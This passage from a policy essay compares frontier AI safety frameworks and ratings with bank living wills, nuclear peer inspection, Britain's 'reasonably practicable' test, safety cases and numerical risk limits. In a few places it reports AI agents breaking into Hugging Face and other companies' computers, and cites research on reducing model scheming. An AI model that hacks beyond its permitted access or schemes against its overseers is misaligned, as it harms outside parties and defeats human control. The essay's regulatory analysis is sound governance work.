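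In risk analysis, OpenAI already scores as high as the combined framework, so on these figures it would gain nothing by copying other developers. The researchers suggest that methods for doing better may not exist yet. A regulator that wanted more would need ideas from another industry or its own staff, because no developer's framework contains them.

The 51% is weaker evidence of what is feasible than it looks. Nobody has run a company under the combined framework, and its parts might not fit together. A company with G42's committee, Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's board committee would still have to decide which of them can order an emergency shutdown. The researchers say that a practice which works at one company might not work at another. They also found that 24 of the 65 highest scores belonged to companies outside the five with the most capable models. Those companies may have had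 good ideas, or they may have found it easy to make promises they did not expect to have to keep. NVIDIA's passage on drills shows that the company was willing to publish the commitment, but a regulator who wanted to know whether drills are practical would need to ask NVIDIA when it last held one.

### Are the "absolute" grades absolute?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers much more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains that matched their expertise, weighing the indicators within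 each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says the grades rest on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". This is true in the sense that nobody graded on a curve, so the best company was not guaranteed an A.

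But the standards are only loosely defined. The scale for risk assessment has a single line for each letter grade. A company earns a B for "robust" assessments with "limited external review" and a C for "partial" ones with "little external input", but the scale does not define "limited" or "little". An A requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the state of the art depends on what other companies are doing. The experts also received a list of relevant laws, but the institute told them that the list did not set thresholds for grades. They entered their marks on a sheet with the nine companies in adjacent columns, and the neighbouring columns probably influenced them.

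The institute publishes average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means that every grader thought the company middling or that some were impressed and others appalled. Small differences in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the table of results and as a C+ in the text.

The experts' opinions still have value despite these problems. A panel like this can notice things that a checklist would miss, and its members wrote comments that a company could act on, such as that OpenAI should stop letting its leaders override its safety advisers. But the problems mean that "absolute" describes the reviewers' intention more than a level that a company could look up in advance and aim for.

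The index is also less independent of SaferAI than a reader might assume. For the domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. They gave Anthropic's framework a B-, whereas SaferAI had given the earlier version 34%. Both put Anthropic first. A regulator who learned only that the company was in the lead would not know whether to be pleased with a B- or alarmed by a 34%. (The two organisations disagree about some of the companies further down.)

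### Seven criteria and no overall grade

Before either of these exercises, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. Two criteria concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Credibility is whether there is evidence behind the framework, and robustness is whether it allows for surprises and failed safeguards. Three more concern whether the company will follow it. Feasibility is whether the commitments are realistic, compliance is whether staff have reasons to comply and someone monitors them, and empowerment is whether those staff have the resources and independence they need. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, determine how much outsiders can verify.

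Graders would give each criterion a letter from A to F, based on how fully the framework satisfies it, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to how severe a catastrophe could be. The paper proposing the rubric admits that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring letters apart, especially in the middle of the scale.

The rubric treats credibility and current best practice as separate things. A company could follow every recommended practice and still fall far short of the ideal framework, which might require it not to train frontier models at all until someone could formally verify that they were safe. A grader who applied that standard could fail every developer. The rubric is therefore a set of criteria like the NRC's, applied to several companies so that people can compare the results.

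The authors also advised against a single overall grade. They noted that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. If graders must combine the results, the authors suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Suppose one framework scores 0.1, 1 and 1, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but the second has the higher product, about 0.22 against 0.1. Multiplication prevents a company from making up for an ineffective framework with good documentation. The suggested formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a power.

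SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both later published overall scores based on averages. Readers like these scores, and journalists can put them in headlines, which matters if the purpose is to embarrass companies into improving.

### Have the rankings produced a race to the top?

Of the eight companies in both the July index and the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta improved its score, from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The other seven scores fell, by almost nothing at Anthropic and by more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek. The average for the eight fell from about 1.56 to 1.39. xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions but did not answer the one for July.

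Ranking may still be useful despite the fall in grades. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. The models had also become more dangerous, so a company might have had to do more just to keep its grade. And nobody knows what the companies would have done without the index. Still, if public grades quickly raised standards, we would expect more than one improvement in eight.

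Stelling and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study and both lost marks on some criteria. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. The comparison did not prevent the change, but it made the change visible to anyone because the researchers had scored both versions on the same criteria.

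Companies can also use comparison when setting their own safety commitments. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model would add beyond what competitors' models already pose. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do, and warned of a race to the bottom. There is a real argument for such clauses, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But if each developer may relax when another does, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. A regulator can avoid this by choosing the benchmark itself and holding companies to the level of the better performers.

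### Living wills

American bank regulators have compared companies' emergency plans for more than a decade, with legal powers that no rating group has. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. In its plan, a bank must explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way if it failed. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, review the plans. If they jointly find a plan "not credible", the bank has to correct it. If the bank does not, the agencies can demand more capital or restrict its growth, and eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

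Congress did not define "credible", so the agencies were in roughly the same position as an AI regulator today. They responded in part with horizontal review, in which one regulator examines the same matter at several firms at once and compares the results. For example, liquidity specialists would look at how each bank expected to find cash while it was failing.

In August 2014 the FDIC announced that it had found none of eleven banks' plans credible. The Federal Reserve told the banks to make improvements but did not join that finding, so the legal penalties could not follow. Both agencies criticised the banks for making unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis, and for not making the structural changes that an orderly bankruptcy would need.

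Ranking those eleven plans would have put one of them first even if none was adequate. The FDIC could reject them all because it could also ask whether each bank could really go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, a test that didn't depend on the other plans. Reading the plans together helped the agencies see how widespread the faults were, but they needed the law's purpose to recognize them as faults.

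The results in April 2016 were more varied. Both agencies found the plans of five out of eight large American banks not credible: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup's plan had shortcomings, but neither agency rejected it. Two expert regulators with the same documents and the same statute disagreed about two of the eight banks, which suggests that reviewing plans side by side does not make the judgment automatic.

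This time the agencies published their letters to the banks and an account of how they had assessed the plans, under headings such as capital, liquidity and governance. The five banks had until October to correct the deficiencies, and four did. In December the agencies barred the fifth, Wells Fargo, from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it produced an acceptable plan, which it did the following spring. The banks changed their plans under pressure that included specific instructions and a penalty, so the episode does not show what comparison alone would have achieved.

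### The failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the bank's parent company did not have to file a living will. The bank itself had filed its first plan only in December 2022, under a separate FDIC rule. The government guaranteed all its deposits, including those far above the insured limit.

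Because the parent was outside the system, its failure is weak evidence about whether comparing living wills works. It is better evidence about comparison in ordinary bank supervision. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors still did not force it to fix the problems in time. An AI regulator could likewise compare developers accurately and fail to act on the results.

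Credit Suisse is a harder case for people who believe in planning. It was one of the eleven banks whose plans the agencies had reviewed in 2014, and it had also spent years preparing for failure under Swiss rules. When it was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss authorities were ready to carry out a formal resolution, but they chose to arrange a takeover by UBS over a weekend, with public guarantees and emergency loans. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that winding up the bank according to the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

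She may have been wrong, and the plan might have worked. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, reviewed the case later that year and considered resolution an option the authorities could have carried out. But in the NRC's terms, the Swiss had a plan that they perhaps could use but would not. Reviewers could have compared the banks' documents and found Credit Suisse's plan as complete as any other without learning whether ministers would use it in a crisis. Preparation may still have helped in ways that are hard to see from outside, since the bank had built up debt that could absorb losses and officials had an alternative while they negotiated.

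### Nuclear plants that grade one another

In December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to work alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They did so largely because they realised that another bad accident at any plant could shut them all down. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

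About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other plants visits each site. The team reads procedures and watches people work in the control room and workshops. It compares what it sees with INPO's standards of excellence, which are meant to be higher than the NRC's minimum, and the plant receives a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives. Rees described an annual meeting at which the executives all learned how one another's plants had done. A poor rating could also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer took the ratings into account when setting them.

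Anyone can read the AI indexes, but their graders see mainly what companies choose to disclose. INPO's inspectors see far more, partly because plant staff can speak frankly without being quoted in a newspaper, and the executives who see the ratings know exactly what a bad one means. The drawback is that residents near a poorly rated plant are not told about its rating.

Embarrassment among peers was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC standing behind it.

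The industry's record did improve greatly. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of trouble in a plant, fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one.

INPO probably contributed to this, since its inspectors found specific problems and reported them to people with the power to fix them, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Every nuclear company joined at about the same time, so there is no group of similar plants without INPO for comparison. In the same years, the NRC tightened its own rules and inspections, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. Economic reform contributed too. A 2012 study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated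 with a rise of about 10% in reactors' operating performance. INPO's ratings are also confidential, so outside researchers cannot easily test whether plants improved after a bad rating.

AI developers would find the arrangement harder to copy than the NRC's standards. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a plant manager could explain a mistake to a visitor from another company without losing customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an engineer lent by one to inspect the other would see information worth a great deal of money. The developers could start by inspecting activities that reveal little about their models, such as shutdown drills.

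## Judging whether the developer has done all that is reasonably practicable

A developer can meet every planning standard and outscore its rivals while leaving out a precaution it could easily afford. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 guards against such omissions by requiring anyone who runs a dangerous activity to make it as safe as is reasonably practicable. They may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Specialists call the remaining level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. If a prosecutor claims that a company could have done more, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done so.

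Model D's 3% limit on complaints took effect too late. A regulator applying the British test would ask why the developer had not chosen 1%. That limit could have taken effect in the first hour if two in three people who saw a bad answer had complained. It would also have closed the service on some nights when nothing was wrong, and the developer could cite those closures in its defence. But it would have to show that the disruption was grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and a few false alarms probably wouldn't be.

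Like the NRC's method, this one doesn't require comparing the plan with rivals' plans or agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. But here the burden of proof falls on the developer. It knows which precautions its engineers proposed, what they would cost and why managers turned them down, so it should not gain by withholding that information. The test also becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper, without a change in the law, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

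### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner named Edwards, who was killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every such road. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

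Lord Justice Asquith said this proof involves weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in "money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner meets the burden of proof if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The Board had not proved its case, so the widow won.

An operator can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of harm, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it, but a British operator would probably have to take it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most British workplace safety law, treats this as a deliberate bias towards safety, and tells its inspectors that the bias also makes some allowance for errors in the estimates. HSE has no formula for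 how large the disproportion must be, but it thinks the disproportion should rise with the risk and should reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each.

Whether a precaution is reasonably practicable does not depend on the company's ability to pay for it. A start-up has to take the same precautions as Google, because HSE wants every firm to compete on the same terms.

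The gross disproportion test has a less secure legal basis than HSE's guidance might suggest. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. SHP also reported that Lord Mance criticised the test in a later case, Baker. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance and make the final decision. A legislature writing an AI law could avoid this uncertainty by putting "grossly disproportionate" into the statute.

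### Relevant good practice

HSE says inspectors usually compare what a company does with relevant good practice rather than weigh costs and risks from scratch. Good practice here means precautions that HSE has already accepted as enough for that hazard, often in its own codes and guidance. Whoever established the practice considered its costs and benefits, so a company that follows it usually doesn't need to consider them again.

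Good practice is the minimum, and a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it unless its alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not reduce risks far enough, and new technology can make a higher standard practicable. If a company has several options at acceptable cost, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as safe.

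The "reasonably practicable" test lets a regulator compare developers without letting the industry set the standard. If a regulator accepted NVIDIA's emergency drills as good practice, another developer would have to hold drills or prove that it had something as good. Even if no developer had ever rehearsed a shutdown at night, the regulator could still demand a rehearsal, since it would cost very little.

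Judging a developer against good practice requires someone to decide which practices are good, and few are settled in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the lack of industry standards as one of the main obstacles to applying established safety methods to frontier AI. The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are an obvious starting point. A regulator who adopted them would have a minimum to enforce, but would still have to specify what each practice requires of a particular model.

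### The chemical plant example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an invented example for cases that good practice does not cover. A process at a chemical plant could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. How much should the company be willing to spend to eliminate the risk?

HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the value of preventing one, then by the yearly chance of an explosion, then by 25 years.

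| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Harm if the plant explodes | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

The company then multiplies £9,283 by a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit the cost can be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

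The plant has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its working life, which is why £93,000 seems very little for 20 lives. If the owners of 4,000 such plants each spent that much, they would spend £372 million to prevent, on average, one explosion.

The example is rough. It uses 2003 prices, whereas the British pipeline operators' association (UKOPA) updated the value per fatality this January in its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The example also leaves out the cost of cleaning up, as UKOPA (2025) noted in its comments on HSE's guidance. Correcting for these might double or triple the answer, but an error in the probability can change it far more.

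Suppose the analysts can say only that the yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the higher probability, the expected harm is about £928,000 and the company might have to spend £9.3 million. A fire-protection system that would eliminate the risk costs £1 million. The company must buy it at the higher probability, where the cost is only slightly above the benefit, but may refuse at the lower probability, where the cost is 108 times the benefit.

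HSE partly addresses this. It warns that the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A company that has not used the most pessimistic value must show that the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the permitted factor by more than the uncertainty. HSE doesn't discuss an uncertainty of a factor of 100, but the same reasoning would apply. The £1 million system costs about 11 times the limit set by the permitted factor of 10, which is well short of 100 times, so the refusal would not be convincing. The company would have to install the system or find better evidence that explosions are rare. That is reasonable to ask of a chemical company, which can study similar plants, but an AI developer might have nothing similar to study.

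### The safety case

An operator usually makes the argument for a complex site in a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* gives the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Model D's developer might claim that its night staff will take a misbehaving model offline before it harms anybody outside the company. It could argue that users' complaints will reveal the problem quickly, that the team leader will act without waiting for the chief executive, and that the shutdown command works. Each step needs evidence, which might be complaint rates, records of unannounced drills and a test of the command. A reviewer who checked the complaint rates would see that the first step fails.

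Britain's nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. Many of them died in the accommodation block while waiting to be evacuated. Managers on connected platforms kept producing for a time after the first explosion, partly because they were reluctant to shut down. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

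An offshore operator has to produce a safety case that identifies what could cause a major accident, shows that those risks are adequately controlled, and explains how the crew would shelter and escape. It may not run the installation until HSE has accepted the case. At nuclear sites, the licence requires safety cases. The operator derives limits from the case, works within them, and reviews the case periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission for the next stage of work.

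At the design stage, HSE can reject a case, ask the operator to consider a different option or use its powers to stop work. Inspectors draw on what they know of other designs, so an operator cannot pass just by defending the one it prefers. This approach gives operators more freedom than the NRC's sixteen standards, because they can choose precautions that suit their sites. But an operator can also choose the argument that is easiest to make, and a reviewer who only follows that argument may never look at the hazard that matters.

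### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

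Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his October 2009 report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that it had not addressed the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel could reach very hot pipes. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint session.

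This was largely because people already assumed the Nimrod was safe, as it had flown for 30 years. Those writing its safety case were collecting documents to support a conclusion they had already reached. Haddon-Cave found the same habit, which he called "paper safety", in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors focused more on whether people had followed the process than on whether the argument was good. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

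Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. The armed services and their regulator would write them, with a major role for front-line crews and maintenance staff. Each type of aircraft would have a single register of risks and one concise case, which its owners would keep up to date throughout its life. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

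In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. But Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. In 2019 the Military Aviation Authority wrote that its recent audits had found the development and use of robust safety cases "poorly defined and understood". The armed forces still found safety cases hard after a recent disaster and an unusually clear diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

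Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records his review's conclusion that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He is probably right, since anyone who examined that compartment with an open mind could have seen the danger. But a regulator will receive the safety cases that companies actually write. It should at least ask the night staff whether they have ever seen the case that describes their actions.

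### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024), an early proposal to use safety cases in AI, argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has researched them.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from conventional safety engineering, think most of this work uses the name "safety case" but omits much of the method. Researchers tend to write the case just before release and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers rely on tests too, but also on the precautions they took during design. An AI developer would similarly have to record why it chose certain training data or methods, and keep revising the case after release.

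Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that writing safety cases harms people's thinking, and that developers would do better to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They are right, but the Nimrod case shows why Greenblatt's objection is a serious one. If a company tells its staff to write an argument that its product is safe, they have a reason to stop looking for risks once they have that argument.

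OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

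Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for both the safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. These proposals address one of the Nimrod's problems, because specific people inside the company would be responsible for the safety case and face consequences if it proved wrong. However, the proposals cover only this kind of training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

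By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). So far, OpenAI's researchers have to persuade only the company itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, then proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. This is close to the British burden of proof, under which an offshore operator has to persuade the regulator, HSE. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the requirement and what part governments might play.

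### When nobody can estimate the risk

Nobody has an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as good as the one in the chemical plant example, and the harm may be almost unlimited. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a company may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't work as arithmetic, because if the harm is infinite, no effort is disproportionate, and the developer would have to give up its models to remove the smallest chance of disaster.

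Defenders have a better reply, which is to start with the cost, since a developer can often measure that quite well. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Suppose another developer spends £100 million a year on such computing, and monitoring would add £20 million. At HSE's 2003 value, 1,000 deaths represent about £1.34 billion of harm, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises that to £13.4 billion. The developer would have to install the monitoring if it reduced the yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people by more than about 1 in 670. For an accident that killed a million people, the threshold would be about 1 in 670,000.

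A regulator can use these thresholds without knowing the true probability. It can ask the developer to show that monitoring would reduce the chance of a million deaths by less than 1 in 670,000 a year, which seems impossible to show. But the same reasoning would require almost any £20 million precaution, even a useless one, because a developer can't rule out such a small benefit. The regulator therefore needs some evidence that a measure works.

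Tests can sometimes provide evidence that one safety measure reduces risk more than another. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This result gives a regulator a reason to prefer that method to a less effective one at a similar cost, although it doesn't show how likely a scheming model is to cause a disaster. The rule about choosing the option with the least remaining risk requires only this kind of comparison. A model might still behave differently outside the test.

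The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. HSE lets a company count permanently lost production as a cost, but if the production is only postponed, the company may count little more than the interest. OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August 2026 looks like a postponement, yet the company could argue that customers who left for a rival would not return. That argument would be much weaker if the regulator required the same pause of every developer, but a national regulator cannot do this when some rivals are abroad.

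Developers could also argue that they are not responsible for what nobody could foresee, since HSE expects companies to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. In 2023 a developer might have argued this about a model that broke into other companies' computers. The argument would be weak after the Hugging Face attack, but the next kind of failure may be as unexpected as that one would have been in 2023.

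The British test is hardest to apply to the decision whether to run a model at all. Suppose shutting down its most capable models would cost a developer £10 billion a year. By the same calculation, the developer would have to shut them down if that reduced the yearly chance of a million deaths by more than about 1 in 1,300. Informed people disagree about whether the risk exceeds that figure, and no safety case yet written could settle it. HSE's guidance gives inspectors little help, because they normally have to accept a design that a business could not exist without and ask how to make it safer. To rule out an activity altogether, HSE relies on a separate upper limit on risk, above which a company cannot use cost as an excuse.

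## Judging against a numerical limit on risk

HSE sets its upper limit on risk as a yearly chance of death. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* gives the limit for workers as 1 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant as 1 in 10,000, and regulators treat a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

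HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires operators of sites with major accident hazards to reduce any risk above the upper limit almost regardless of cost. If the risk is between the two figures, the operator must show that it has done all that is reasonably practicable, with more thorough evidence for higher risks. If the risk is below the lower figure, the operator can usually rely on established good practice, provided the practice is up to date and fits the site.

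HSE first published this approach in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended it beyond the nuclear industry. The limits can differ, and HSE explained in the 1992 edition of the original document that people accept some hazards more readily than others.

A limit on each person's risk would do little to restrain AI developers. If AI systems killed 1,000 people at random worldwide each year, each person's annual chance of being killed would be about 1 in 8 million, well within the range British regulators call broadly acceptable. An AI regulator would need a limit on the chance of a single accident that kills many people.

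Numerical limits on risk exist, but they vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures, for fixed installations and tunnels, were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. These activities may not be comparable, but two careful countries set limits that differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator has no single accepted figure to copy.

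### Why a limit appeals

People who want a numerical limit think the other tests are too easy to satisfy. The plans around Indian Point met the federal criteria, but Witt's firm thought they would not protect people from a fast release of radiation. Comparing developers with one another can also set a low standard, since a developer that matched the best published provision on all 65 of SaferAI's criteria would still score only 51%.

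What counts as reasonable also depends on a company's profits. In the earlier example, a developer that would lose £10 billion a year by shutting down its most capable models had to do so only if the shutdown cut the yearly chance of a million deaths by more than about 1 in 1,300. If the models became twice as profitable, that threshold would rise to about 1 in 670. The developer could then impose twice the risk on everybody else, whereas a fixed limit would stay the same however profitable the models were.

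In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Those pledges included no numerical limit on risk. But a company can change a limit it sets for itself just as easily, so this is a reason to have a regulator set the limit.

### Asking developers for their estimates

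*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025) reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, but they spoke only for themselves.

Collman and colleagues found that no company had stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. The companies listed dangers they could foresee, planned tests for them and promised safeguards. The researchers wanted estimates of the chance that a company would fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect one, or be unable to provide adequate safeguards, and of the risk that would remain.

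Critics would attack any such number as a guess, but Collman and colleagues reply that the purpose of stating it is largely to let outsiders see the guess and dispute it. They add that even a rough estimate is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance.

A rough estimate may be a good reason to stop a developer if it is far above the limit. Suppose a developer believed there was a 0.2% chance each year that its models would kill everyone. Every member of the public would then face 20 times the British limit for a nuclear plant, and the risk would still be far above that limit if the correct figure were 0.1% or 0.3%. But a rough estimate below the limit is a poor reason to let a developer proceed. A developer that put the chance at one in a billion would pass, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

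Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid honest estimates of risk because the results would make them look reckless. That may be true of some, but a company that thinks the risk is negligible also has little to gain from publishing a number it can't defend.

Several of the frameworks they reviewed are now out of date, but the complaint still applies. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and wanted OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when its models crossed a threshold.

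### Turning a limit into instructions

A limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe is little help to an engineer deciding whether to continue a training run. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to translate such a limit into measurements that staff can make.

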